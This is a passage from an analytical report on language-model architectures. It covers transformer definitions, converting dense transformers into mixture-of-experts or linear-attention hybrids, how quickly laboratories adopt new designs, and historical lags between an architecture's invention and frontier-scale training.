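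Whether K3 counts as a transformer depends on the definition. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* requires attention layers to do most of the mixing of information between tokens, and counts linear attention as attention. K3 easily qualifies, since all 93 of its layers use standard or linear attention. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* requires multi-head self-attention at the model's core. K3 has that in only 24 layers, so the answer depends on what "core" means. Ai2, the institute that trained Olmo Hybrid, treats "hybrid models" and "transformers" as separate kinds, which would exclude K3.

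The definition that counts linear attention relies on names, so it separates models that work in nearly the same way. K3 meets it, but Nvidia's Nemotron-H, which has 54 Mamba-2 layers and 10 attention layers, does not. Tan and colleagues write Mamba-2's memory as a sum over earlier tokens, in which each token's weight is a match between two vectors multiplied by a decay factor. Linear attention with a forget gate has the same form, although the two designs reached it from different directions.

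A more useful test of whether a change creates a new architecture would be how much a developer has to rebuild. Replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm takes a few lines of code and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. To move most of K3's layers to a fixed-size memory, Moonshot had to write new software for training and for reusing stored text. By this test, K3 is a new architecture, with a transformer's attention in a quarter of its layers. Mixture of experts also counts as a new architecture.

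The wager's looser word "Transformer-like" probably favours Frankle even if a hybrid ranks first, because the leading open-weight hybrids all keep some attention layers. K3 would not settle the bet, because two closed models scored higher when it came out. The developers of the leading closed models don't publish their architectures, so on 1 January Frankle and Rush may have to agree on a winner without knowing what kind of network ranks first.

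## Converting trained transformers into new architectures

Testing a new architecture properly usually takes a large training run, which few laboratories can afford. Conversion avoids most of that cost by replacing some parts of a trained transformer, keeping the rest of its weights and training the result briefly. The two main routes are upcycling, which turns a dense model into a mixture of experts, and linearising, which replaces attention layers with linear attention or another fixed-size memory.

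### Upcycling

Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Upcycling*, gave the basic recipe:

1. Copy the dense model's attention layers, normalisation layers and word tables unchanged.
2. In half of the layers, replace the feed-forward step with 32 experts, each an exact copy of the old step.
3. Add a router with random weights.
4. Continue training with the same settings as before.

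The experts start as copies of the same network E from the dense model, so the conversion can leave the layer's output unchanged at first. If the router gives two experts the weights 0.73 and 0.27, the output is 0.73·E(x) + 0.27·E(x) = E(x), the same as in the dense model. The copies then diverge because they receive different tokens. Quality still dropped at first in the Google experiments, probably because the routing method left some tokens without an expert and the router's weights didn't always add up to 1.

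"Sparse Upcycling" tested converting trained dense models into mixture-of-experts models, using vision transformers and T5 language models. Raising ViT-B/16's score by one point on an ImageNet test with ten labelled examples per category took 58% more training time if the model stayed dense and 13% more if it was upcycled. Upcycled T5 models beat their dense counterparts by 1.5 to 2 points on SuperGLUE after about 50% extra training.

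Compared with training from scratch, upcycling a dense model into a mixture-of-experts model saves compute only for someone who already has the dense model. A mixture-of-experts language model trained from random weights needed about 120% of the dense model's training budget to catch up with the upcycled one. By then the upcycled model had also used 120%, in addition to the 100% that went into training the dense model.

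Ai2 found a smaller advantage in *OLMoE* (2024). It upcycled a one-billion-parameter dense model that had trained on 2 trillion tokens, and a sparse model trained from scratch caught up after about 500 billion tokens. Ai2 suggested that the upcycled weights were already close to the best ones for a dense model, which left the experts little room to change. An upcycled model must also keep some of the dense model's design choices, such as how its weights were initialised. Ai2 trained its final model from scratch.

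Upcycling also increases the compute needed to run a model, because each token typically passes through two experts instead of one feed-forward step. A later paper with the same main title, *Sparse Upcycling* (2024), calls the method "inference inefficient finetuning" in its subtitle.

Developers have used upcycling for several released models, including MiniCPM, Alibaba's Qwen2 and reportedly Mixtral 8x7B. Upcycling can't have shortened the time mixture of experts took to reach frontier scale, though, because Google had trained GLaM at that scale a year before the method was published.

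### Linearising

Attention is harder to replace because the new layer has to do the same job with a fixed-size memory. *LoLCATs* (Zhang, Arora and colleagues, 2024) kept the trained query, key and value matrices and added two small learned functions, φ_q and φ_k, which serve the same purpose as Performer's random function.

The conversion has two steps. In the first, called attention transfer, the team ran text through the original model and trained only the new functions, so that each linear layer's output ŷ matched the output y of the attention layer it would replace:

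loss = average of (y − ŷ)²

During this step, every layer received its input from the original model, so errors in one layer didn't affect the next. For Llama 3 8B, the new functions have 16.8 million weights, about 0.2% of the model. In the second step, the team swapped in the linear layers and trained the model to predict the next token. They adjusted only the attention matrices, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which learns a small correction to each matrix instead of retraining it.

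The first version lowered Llama 3 8B's MMLU score from 66.6 to 24.2, about the 25 expected from guessing on a test with four options. The linear layers were worst at copying attention that put nearly all its weight on a few tokens. Zhang and colleagues then had each layer use ordinary attention for the 64 most recent tokens and linear attention for earlier ones, which raised the score to 52.8.

They also converted the whole Llama 3.1 family. These are the MMLU scores:

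| Model | Original | Converted | Converted without attention transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.1 | 54.9 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.8 | 67.7 | 28.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 83.0 | 72.2 | 33.9 |

The largest conversion took about 450 chip-hours, or roughly $900 at $2 per chip-hour. Zhang and colleagues say that it closed 78% of the gap to the original, but they measure the gap from the version without attention transfer. The converted model got 28% of the questions wrong, compared with 17% for the original. It matched or beat the original on five common-sense and science tests, so those tests alone would not show the loss.

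In October 2025, the start-up Manifest AI released Brumby-14B. It replaced every attention layer of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B with "power retention", a relative of linear attention with a larger fixed-size memory, and retrained the model for about $4,000. By the company's figures, Brumby beat Qwen3-14B on some mathematics tests but scored clearly lower on MMLU.

### Keeping some attention layers

Most recent conversions produce hybrids, so researchers must choose which attention layers to keep. There are about 1.2 million ways to choose seven layers from a 28-layer model.

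In *Jet-Nemotron*, Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia searched for which layers of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models should keep full attention and which could use linear attention. They froze the feed-forward weights during the search, gave every layer both a full-attention and a linear-attention path, and trained the network with a random choice of paths at each step. This let them compare arrangements without training each one separately. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, only two attention layers were critical for the MMLU benchmark, and two or three, not necessarily the same ones, were critical for retrieval.

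The team then compared existing linear layers in the chosen arrangement. Gated DeltaNet did best, and the team added a convolution whose weights depend on the text. The resulting 2-billion-parameter model scored higher than Qwen3-1.7B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and generated text up to 53.6 times faster with 256,000 tokens of context.

The conversion took 400 billion tokens, about a third more than GPT-3's whole training run. Three groups have since made conversion much cheaper:

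- Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, needed 2.3 billion tokens. They trained a linear replacement for each layer of a Qwen3 model, swapped the replacements in one at a time, and kept full attention in the quarter of layers where the swap hurt recall most relative to common-sense scores. The hybrid then learned to match the original's predictions.
- Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, chose all the layers together, because two layers may do overlapping work. Each layer has a gate that blends full and linear attention. Training adjusts only the gates, with a penalty for relying on full attention. Choosing the layers took 2.1 chip-hours, against about 2,560 for Jet-Nemotron's search by their estimate.
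- Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taylor-Calibrate*, improved the starting point. Copying the old attention matrices doesn't settle how fast the new memory should fade, so they set this from the original model's behaviour. If an attention head looks back 100 tokens on average, its replacement starts with a memory that halves every 100 tokens. This and related changes cut the training needed to reach the same quality by a factor of 4.9 to 9.2.

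The search also needs less compute than it used to. *DASH* (2026) describes a search that takes minutes on a single GPU and produced hybrids with better long-text retrieval than the released Jet-Nemotron models.

### Whether recall survives

Benchmarks with short inputs can hide the main weakness of a converted model. Chen and colleagues used an earlier method to linearise all of Qwen3-1.7B's attention layers. The resulting model averaged 56.0 on common-sense tests, compared with 55.9 for their hybrid and 58.5 for the original. When the models had to find a planted fact in a 32,000-token text, the fully linear model succeeded 2% of the time and the hybrid 94%.

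The hybrids differ a good deal among themselves. These are results for an easy and a hard version of the planted-fact test, from the same paper:

| Model | Easy, 32,000 tokens | Easy, 128,000 | Easy, 256,000 | Hard, 32,000 | Hard, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (original) | 100 | 96.4 | 17.0 | 100 | 14.8 |
| Jet-Nemotron-2B | 99.8 | 0 | 0 | 84.0 | 0 |
| Chen and colleagues' 2B hybrid | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 87.2 | 44.8 |

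Jet-Nemotron's 53.6-fold speed-up applies at 256,000 tokens. In a rival team's test at that length, the model found none of the facts planted in the text. Small differences in set-up are unlikely to explain a score of zero.

The table also seems to show a hybrid overtaking the transformer it came from, but only at lengths the original handles badly. At 32,000 tokens, the hybrid was 13 points worse on the hard version. The original's long-text scores are also unreliable. Chen and colleagues used a standard method called YaRN to extend Qwen3-1.7B's range and got 96.4 on the easy version at 128,000 tokens. Lan and colleagues also used YaRN and got 3.8 for the same model. Whether a hybrid beats the original at these lengths therefore depends heavily on which team measured the original.

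Lan and colleagues came closest to matching the original transformer. Their 1.7-billion-parameter hybrid scored 96.6 on the hard version at 32,000 tokens, where the original scored 99.8, and 94.4 at 128,000 tokens. On three tests of extracting facts from documents, their best version averaged 70.2 and the original 67.9. With the same method, the 0.6-billion-parameter model lost about seven points on those tests. The three 2026 papers converted transformers of at most 8 billion parameters, so it's unknown whether the results hold for the sizes that laboratories sell.

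Converted models may also lose what they learned after pretraining. Chen and colleagues warn that converting on ordinary web text can weaken a model's ability to follow instructions, and that this affects every existing distillation method for making hybrids.

### What the $4,000 leaves out

Brumby's price can be compared with the cost of pretraining the model it started from. According to Featherless' *Qwen3 14B Base* (2025), Qwen3-14B has 14.8 billion parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens:

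6 × (14.8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Pretraining would take about 2.2 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, or $4.5 million at $2 an hour. Manifest AI reported that the conversion used 32 H100s for 60 hours, which is 1,920 chip-hours and agrees with its price of about $4,000. The conversion was therefore over 1,000 times cheaper than pretraining.

But Alibaba had already paid for the pretraining and released the weights for free. Without them, Manifest AI would have needed millions of dollars to get a model of the same quality. The $4,000 also excludes the research that led to power retention and any earlier attempts that failed. It is a fair estimate of the cost of changing the architecture of a 14-billion-parameter model, but almost no use for estimating the cost of creating such a model.

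### Effect on the lag

Conversion lets researchers run medium-scale tests that they could not otherwise afford. Gu and colleagues argue that it can filter out weak designs, because a design that does badly in a converted model is unlikely to succeed in full pretraining. They concede that the designs that do well may not be the best ones to train from scratch.

Screening designs by conversion can reject good ones, though. Zhou and colleagues' results show that the same linear layer can look much better or worse depending on its starting values. A converted layer also has to imitate attention, so the test favours designs that resemble attention. When Chen and colleagues trained small versions of their hybrid from scratch, these models handled texts far longer than their training examples even better than the converted models did.

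Conversion also makes some designs look better than they are. Jet-Nemotron's feed-forward layers started with weights from a trained full-attention model. These layers hold most of a transformer's weights and probably much of its factual knowledge. A conversion can show that a linear layer can replace attention in a trained network, but not that a network with that layer would have learned as much from random weights or that its training would stay stable at a hundred times the compute. MiniMax discovered the weakness of its hybrid only after a large pretraining run, and a converted model might not have revealed it.

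Differences in training data also complicate comparisons with other recurrent models. A Llama 3 8B converted with LoLCATs scored 52.8 on MMLU, while a 7-billion-parameter Mamba trained from scratch scored 33.3. Llama 3 8B had trained on 15 trillion tokens and the Mamba model on 1.2 trillion, so the gap may come more from the amount of training text than from the difference in layers.

A converted model shouldn't count as its new architecture's first frontier-scale run. If the original model's training compute counted, linear attention would have reached the frontier in October 2024, four years and four months after its first paper, when Zhang and colleagues converted Llama 3.1-405B. But the linear layers in that model had trained for only a few hundred chip-hours. Conversion can help researchers decide sooner whether a design deserves a large training budget, but the design still needs a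 large training run to reach frontier scale.

Most large hybrids with published training methods were pretrained from scratch, which Chen and colleagues describe as typical of such models, including Alibaba's and Nvidia's. The best-known exception among leading open-weight models is DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from September 2025. DeepSeek started from its V3.1 model and added a scoring step that picks which earlier tokens to attend to. It first trained that step alone, then the whole model on about 940 billion tokens, roughly 6% of the number used to pretrain V3. This was a smaller change than linearising, because the model still stores every past token and computes exact attention over the ones it selects. Google's DiffusionGemma and Ant Group's LLaDA2.0 are also conversions, though they changed how the model generates text and kept most of the network. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could have converted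 a flagship model in any of these ways without outsiders knowing.

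## How fast other laboratories adopt an architecture once it is proven

A laboratory can adopt another team's architecture by converting an existing model, but most adopters train a new one. How long that takes depends on what they know about the original and how much compute they can buy. The best-documented case is GPT-3, although other laboratories were copying the decision to train a very large transformer, not a new architecture.

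### After GPT-3

In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight similar models to see how quickly other developers caught up. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it was dense, learned to predict the next token and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train. Seven of the nine met this definition. To count as a replication, a model had to start from random weights, use the same architecture as the original and score within 2% of it on the same benchmarks.

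By December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, DeepMind had a better model called Gopher. The first successful replication of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months and came out in May 2022. It barely counted as a replication, because it scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks. The volunteer group EleutherAI also tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded when Cottier wrote.

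The seven-month lag for Gopher is measured to the date when DeepMind developed the model. DeepMind published it in December 2021, which makes the lag 19 months by publication date. Cottier estimates that DeepMind could have published about nine months earlier than it did, and that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 about four months earlier. He thinks both companies delayed publication partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model, and that the delays probably slowed other developers, though he doesn't say by how much.

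Cottier found that the main obstacle was the cost of compute. He estimated that the average project spent about 16 times as much on compute as on salaries. The cost fell quickly. He estimated that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 but only about $1.7 million for OPT-175B, partly because Meta had newer chips. Including experiments and failed attempts, the totals were $49 million and $6 million.

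Expertise was the second most important factor, and money could partly replace it. Only the top three to seven laboratories had the people and hardware to replicate GPT-3 on a compute budget of $2 million. With $10 million, a team could afford more mistakes, so about four people with two years' experience training large language models would have been enough.

DeepMind and Google already had the compute, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier concludes that they hadn't realised how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve with scale, until OpenAI showed them. If OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor its scaling laws, he guesses that another developer would have arrived at one or the other after about six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. He warns that many of his estimates span a factor of ten and that he generalised from a few cases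 in one narrow field.

### Mixture of experts

Mixtral 8x7B mattered because outsiders could download, fine-tune and run it. Li (2026) points out in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* that it used no new routing method. The table starts with Mixtral, then gives the first open-weight mixture-of-experts model with more than 100 billion parameters from each of seven other developers whose open models have been among the strongest.

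| Developer | Model | Date | Months after Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 5 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | 13 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | April 2025 | 16 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 16 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 19 |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 20 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | GLM-4.5 | August 2025 | 20 |

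It took 16 months after Mixtral's release for a majority of the eight developers to move to mixture-of-experts models. Counting Alibaba's move from its smaller 57-billion-parameter model, released in June 2024, doesn't change this result. The choice of developers is a matter of judgement, but adding AI21 and Snowflake, which both released mixture-of-experts models in 2024, doesn't change the month in which a majority had moved.

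Only two of the models in the table came out before DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and the rest followed within eight months. DeepSeek-V3 can't have prompted all of the later models, because MiniMax-01 appeared within weeks of it, and Meta and Alibaba had at most four months, which is barely enough time for a large training run. DeepSeek-V2, which came out in May 2024 with a detailed report, is a more plausible influence on those three developers. Moonshot, OpenAI and Z.ai had more time to react to V3.

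Other developers didn't copy DeepSeek's design exactly. According to Li, Qwen3-235B uses 8 of 128 experts per token but has no shared expert, and gpt-oss-120b uses 4 of 128.

After that, most developers of large open models adopted mixture of experts. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes leading Chinese models as having moved to it "almost unanimously" within a year. By 30 April 2026, the three highest-scoring open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index (2026) were all mixture-of-experts models with a trillion or more parameters. Newcomers now start with the architecture too. Raschka (2026) reports in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* that Arcee AI, a small US company, began releasing a 400-billion-parameter model with 13 billion active parameters in January 2026.

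Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a public catalogue of model designs, lists 21 models with more than 100 billion parameters released between 26 August and 23 November 2026. All 21 use mixture of experts. The largest dense model in the same period has 33 billion parameters.

### Hybrids with linear attention

Hybrids have spread less evenly. The table shows developers that adopted linear-attention or state-space layers from 2025 onwards, and what their newer models use.

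| Developer | First large hybrid | Date | Newer models, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | sparse attention in all 60 layers |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-H | April 2025 | still mostly Mamba-2 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | still mostly Gated DeltaNet |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi Linear | October 2025 | still mostly Kimi Delta Attention |
| Ant Group | Ling 2.5 | February 2026 | mostly Kimi Delta Attention in Ling 3.0 |
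| Upstage | Solar Open 2 | July 2026 | – |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3-Flash | August 2026 | sparse attention in the larger GLM-5.4 |

A dash means that the developer has released nothing newer that appears in the catalogue.

MiniMax clearly withdrew from hybrid architectures after its large hybrid model proved weak at multi-step reasoning. It is less clear whether Z.ai has done the same. Z.ai used Kimi Delta Attention in 34 of the 45 layers of GLM-5.3-Flash, a model with 320 billion parameters, but in none of the layers of GLM-5.4, which has about 750 billion parameters and came out three months later. Z.ai may have been disappointed with the results, or it may just build the two series separately.

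Upstage, Z.ai and Ant Group all adopted Kimi Delta Attention within about a year of Moonshot's paper. Kimi K3, the first very large model with this layer, came out in July 2026, the same month as Upstage's Solar Open 2 and one month before Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash. Upstage and Z.ai must therefore have committed to the design before it was proven at scale, probably based on the Kimi Linear paper and its 48-billion-parameter model.

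Even so, hybrids are still a minority. Of the 21 large models in Raschka's catalogue, five have linear-attention or Mamba layers, and two of those are further-trained versions of Kimi K3. Hybrids make up five of the 11 models in Tan and colleagues' list of the strongest open-weight models in September 2026. Two years and eight months after Jamba, hybrids had not reached a majority, whereas mixture of experts reached one in 16 months.

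DeepSeek's sparse attention spread faster. DeepSeek released it in September 2025, and Z.ai built it into GLM-5 in February 2026, according to ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*. By November, Raschka had listed it, sometimes in modified form, in models from Z.ai, Tencent, Mistral, Baidu, Moonshot and the start-up NaiveAI. Moonshot produced Kimi K3.1 Pro less than four months after Kimi K3 by converting K3's 24 full-attention layers to sparse attention during further training. Adopting sparse attention requires much less rebuilding than adopting linear attention.

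### How designs travel

The spread of an architecture is easiest to trace through published papers and open weights. In K2-Horizon, the 2026 model family from the Institute of Foundation Models, the three mid-sized dense models take their depth, width and number of attention heads from Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The two sparse models, the larger with 375 billion parameters, follow DeepSeek's 2024 mixture-of-experts design. The institute has released its training data and code as well as the weights, so other teams can copy the whole process.

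Cottier estimated that publishing the settings of a GPT-3-like model, such as its layer sizes and learning rate, saves anyone replicating it about 8% of the compute cost. The lack of open training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta, which had more engineers, by two weeks.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) names three ways that knowledge spreads between laboratories: researchers change jobs, they gossip, and they reconstruct a rival's work from the little it has published. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. Several laboratories also followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months. Knowing that an approach works helps a great deal, because a laboratory can then concentrate on it. The laboratory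 still has to find the details by experiment and then run the training, which Epoch AI estimates takes around three months.

A new design also needs software to run it. Programs that serve language models contain code for particular types of layer, so a model with an unfamiliar layer runs slowly or not at all until someone adds support. Mistral contributed code to vLLM, a widely used serving program, when it released Mixtral. Moonshot had to write new software before it could serve K3 efficiently. The institute's published code for K2-Horizon includes a version of llama.cpp, which people use to run models on their own computers. The first adopter of a design does most of this work and later adopters can reuse it, which may be one reason several laboratories chose Kimi Delta Attention instead of inventing their own layer.

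### How far open models trail closed ones

People often measure how fast laboratories catch up by comparing open and closed models on benchmarks. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, up from three months for 2023 to October 2025.

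The test is lenient because it counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark scores. If the open model must score higher outright, the gap grows to six months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index and reports a gap of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026.

More specialised tests show longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of 6–7 months in cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months on a test of reading furniture-assembly photographs. Public benchmarks also understate the gap, by almost a factor of two according to *How far behind are open models*, which compares them with private benchmarks whose questions developers can't see. One likely reason is that developers of open models tune them harder for public tests. Closed laboratories may also withhold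 their best models, which would hide more of the gap. Six months or more is probably a better estimate than four.

None of these figures measures the spread of architectures. A laboratory can catch up in capability without changing its network, by spending more on compute, using better data or training on a stronger model's answers. For example, DeepSeek used the outputs of R1, a mixture-of-experts model, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which are dense networks without experts. Most of R1's mathematical skill transferred. In Epoch AI's comparison, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 94.3% on a set of mathematics problems, against 97.3% for R1.

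Nearly all the leading open models now use mixture of experts, as Gemini does, but they still trail the leading closed models. Epoch AI thinks compute is the main reason, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

### Closed laboratories

The dates above come from published designs, so they can be badly wrong for developers that don't publish theirs. The mixture-of-experts table lists OpenAI at August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b. If SemiAnalysis was right that GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model, OpenAI was using the design by March 2023, nine months before Mixtral and 29 months before the date in the table.

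A company can also seem to adopt a design when it has only started to publish its models. Baidu kept its main models closed until 2025, when it released the weights of ERNIE 4.5. Epoch AI notes that Baidu cited DeepSeek as a reason. ERNIE 4.5 uses mixture of experts, but the weights don't show when Baidu first used the design. Some of the apparent rush to adopt mixture of experts in 2025 may therefore be due to companies becoming more open about their models.

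Cottier predicted in 2022, with 70% confidence, that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less about their language models, and they now do. No leak about hybrids is as detailed as the one about GPT-4. The closed laboratories can read Moonshot's and DeepSeek's papers just as Z.ai can, and they have more compute to test the ideas, so they may have moved to hybrids earlier than the open developers.

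## What delayed each architecture, and whether the next would be faster

Most of the leading open-model developers followed Mixtral in adopting mixture of experts within 16 months. The time a design took to become worth adopting varied far more, from zero to 32 years. The table uses the same criteria for start and end dates in every case, and gives a second lag where the choice of start or end point matters.

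| Design | First paper | First match with the incumbent | First frontier-scale run | Lag | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 1980 | 1998 (digits), 2012 (photographs) | AlexNet, 2012 | 32 years (23 from 1989) | compute and labelled data |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | January 2017 | GLaM, December 2021 | 30 years (59 months from 2017) | unstable training, strong dense rivals |
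| LSTMs | 1997 | 2013 | translation model, 2014 | 17 years | training methods, then compute |
| Image diffusion | 2015 | 2020 | GLIDE, December 2021 | 81 months (18 from 2020) | poor early results, few researchers |
| Transformers | June 2017 | June 2017 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 35 months (28 to T5-11B) | software, and evidence that scale would pay |
| Capsule networks | 2017 | 2017 (digits only) | none | 9 years so far | no gain from depth |
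| Reformer, Linformer, Performer | 2020 | none at ordinary text lengths | none | about 6 years so far | little real speed-up |
| Linear attention | June 2020 | disputed | possibly Kimi K3, July 2026 | 6 years or more | poor recall, immature software |
| Vision transformers | October 2020 | October 2020 | ViT-H/14, October 2020 | 0 | none |
| Text diffusion | 2021 | 2025 (small models) | none | 5 years or more | high training compute |
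| State-space models | October 2021 | disputed | possibly Jamba 1.5 Large, August 2024 | 34 months, or 5 years so far | poor recall |
| Hyena | February 2023 | February 2023 (small models) | Evo 2 (DNA), February 2025 | 24 months | no large test on language |
| RetNet, RWKV, xLSTM, Titans | 2023–24 | small models only | none | 2 to 3 years so far | no sponsor |

### What held them back

Slow chips delayed only the oldest architectures. AlexNet would have taken about 60,000 years to train on the workstation that LeCun's group used in 1989.

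For the later designs, we can use DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero to estimate when somebody first had enough compute. It used about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP in October 2017, roughly half of what GPT-3 and GLaM each later used, four times GLIDE's total and nearly 40 times ViT-H/14's. By this measure, a shortage of chips explains only the first 4 of the transformer's 35 months, 9 of 59 for sparse mixture of experts, and 31 of 81 for diffusion. These figures are somewhat too low for the language models, because AlphaGo Zero's run was easier to split across chips.

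The most common cause of delay was that the first version didn't train well. The original LSTM had no forget gate, the early routers in mixture-of-experts models overloaded a few experts, and it took five years to find a better loss function for diffusion models, though it needed no extra computation. Researchers found these fixes by experiment, mostly on small models. More chips would have allowed more experiments, but researchers also had to think the design was worth pursuing.

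A shortage of labelled data held back convolutional networks more than it did any later architecture. Poor fit with GPUs explains much of the trouble with capsule networks and Reformer, and it also slowed linear attention. But LSTMs fit GPUs badly too, and they still reached the frontier.

Lack of money and lack of belief in an architecture are hard to separate as causes of delay. RWKV and xLSTM lacked the funding for a large run, while Microsoft could have paid for a large RetNet but apparently wasn't interested. Large test runs have also become more expensive. A run a tenth the size of GPT-3 cost about $1 million in 2020, while a run a tenth the size of Grok 4 would cost about $80 million at $2 per chip-hour.

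### Whether lags have become shorter

The lags fall from decades to months down the table, partly because a design published in 2020 can't yet have a lag of 17 years. A fairer test is to count how many designs reached the frontier within three years of their first paper.

Four designs in the table date from before 2017 (convolutional networks, the 1991 mixture of experts, LSTMs and the 2015 form of diffusion), and none of them reached frontier-scale training. Fourteen date from January 2017 to October 2023, counting the 2017 mixture of experts and the 2020 form of diffusion as new designs. Four of those 14 reached that scale (transformers, vision transformers, diffusion and Hyena), or five with state-space models if Jamba 1.5 Large qualifies.

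The speed-up is probably real, because the early group contains only designs that eventually succeeded, which should have raised its score, and the factor-of-ten rule was looser in those decades. The size of the speed-up is much less certain. The recent successes had less left to develop, since ViT adapted a working transformer and the 2020 diffusion paper built on a five-year-old idea. If diffusion were dated from 2015, the recent score would drop to three or four out of 13. The recent failures were also chosen from the famous ones.

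### The argument that the scaling is already done

Scott Alexander expects the next step to be fast because, he argues, most of the time between the transformer and ChatGPT was spent scaling up, which nobody has to repeat. GPT-3 came out 35 months into that 65-month interval, so scaling up to GPT-3 took a little over half of it. Some of the remaining time went on a separate discovery, training on human feedback, which turned language models into usable chatbots and which his Astral Codex Ten essay dates to 2022.

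Some of the scaling work carries over to a new design. Software for dividing matrix multiplications among thousands of chips works for any network built mostly from matrix multiplications, and labs now know how to run such jobs. This helps less when a design uses unfamiliar operations, as Moonshot and MiniMax both found with linear attention. Researchers still have to justify a large budget for each new design.

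Alexander also estimates when the next big idea will come, using Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they have already lasted. In its usual form:

chance of lasting at least s more years = t / (t + s)

Here t is the age so far. The transformer is nine years old, so it has a 9/12, or 75%, chance of going unreplaced for three more years, and a 25% chance of having a successor by then. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the same calculation gives a 25% chance within about five years. He treats these figures as cautious because the number of AI researchers keeps growing.

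The rule is a weak guide. In June 2016 the LSTM was 19 years old, so the rule gave a 5% chance that something would replace it within a year, and the transformer appeared twelve months later. One miss doesn't refute a 5% forecast, but there are too few cases to show that the rule does better than a guess. It also predicts only when a new design will be invented, and most of the designs in the table never got past that stage.

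He expects laboratories to ignore new paradigms while language models keep improving with scale. If progress stalls, he predicts a few months of confusion while they try existing proposals, before scaling resumes where it left off. The hybrids count against the first claim, because Moonshot, Alibaba and Nvidia all replaced most of their attention layers while ordinary transformers were still improving. "A few months" also seems optimistic, since even Moonshot took nine months to go from its own Kimi Delta Attention to K3.

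### The last time a large scale-up looked affordable

Andy Jones made a similar argument about GPT-3 in *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020). He defined an overhang as a period when people could already build a far more powerful system but hadn't noticed. He estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million for compute and perhaps $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital investment. A company of that size could afford $1 billion for a run 100 times larger, and Jones expected such projects within months. He thought a run 1,000 times larger was plausible in the very near term.

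Jones was right about the money but wrong about the speed:

| Model | Months after GPT-3 | Training compute relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 17 | 3 times |
| GPT-4 | 34 | about 65 times |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 43 | about 160 times |
| Grok 4 | 62 | about 1,600 times |

GPT-4's increase was about 4.4 times a year, slightly below the fivefold yearly trend since 2020. If there was an overhang, companies used it up at the normal pace.

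Jones had listed possible obstacles to scaling up. He calculated that GPT-3 took about 500 GPU-years, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in a quarter, so several companies scaling up 100-fold would exhaust the supply. Connecting 500,000 chips would be a different problem from connecting 500, and he warned that testing new methods for it might take longer than months. He also worried that the scaling laws would break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times GPT-3's compute. GPT-4 used about 24 times as much compute as that threshold.

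He underestimated how much text would be needed. He assumed the amount would grow with the square root of compute, so a model trained with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would need 10 trillion tokens. GPT-4 reportedly used 13 trillion tokens with only 65 times GPT-3's compute, because DeepMind had found in 2022 that large models needed much more text.

A commenter under the post instead blamed the delay on labs' doubts about scaling, much as Gwern did in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Two years later, a reply in the same thread reported that Google Brain and DeepMind had both moved enormously towards scaling. Companies that could afford the larger run, and had a published example showing it would be worthwhile, still took 34 months. Outsiders can't tell how much of that time went on changing minds and how much on setting up hardware.

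### How much a new design gains on existing clusters

A new architecture could also cause a jump by using existing hardware much better. Kimi K3 is the best recent test, since Moonshot trained a substantially new design on a large cluster and claimed about 2.5 times K2's scaling efficiency. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so a 2.5-fold gain equals about seven months of growth.

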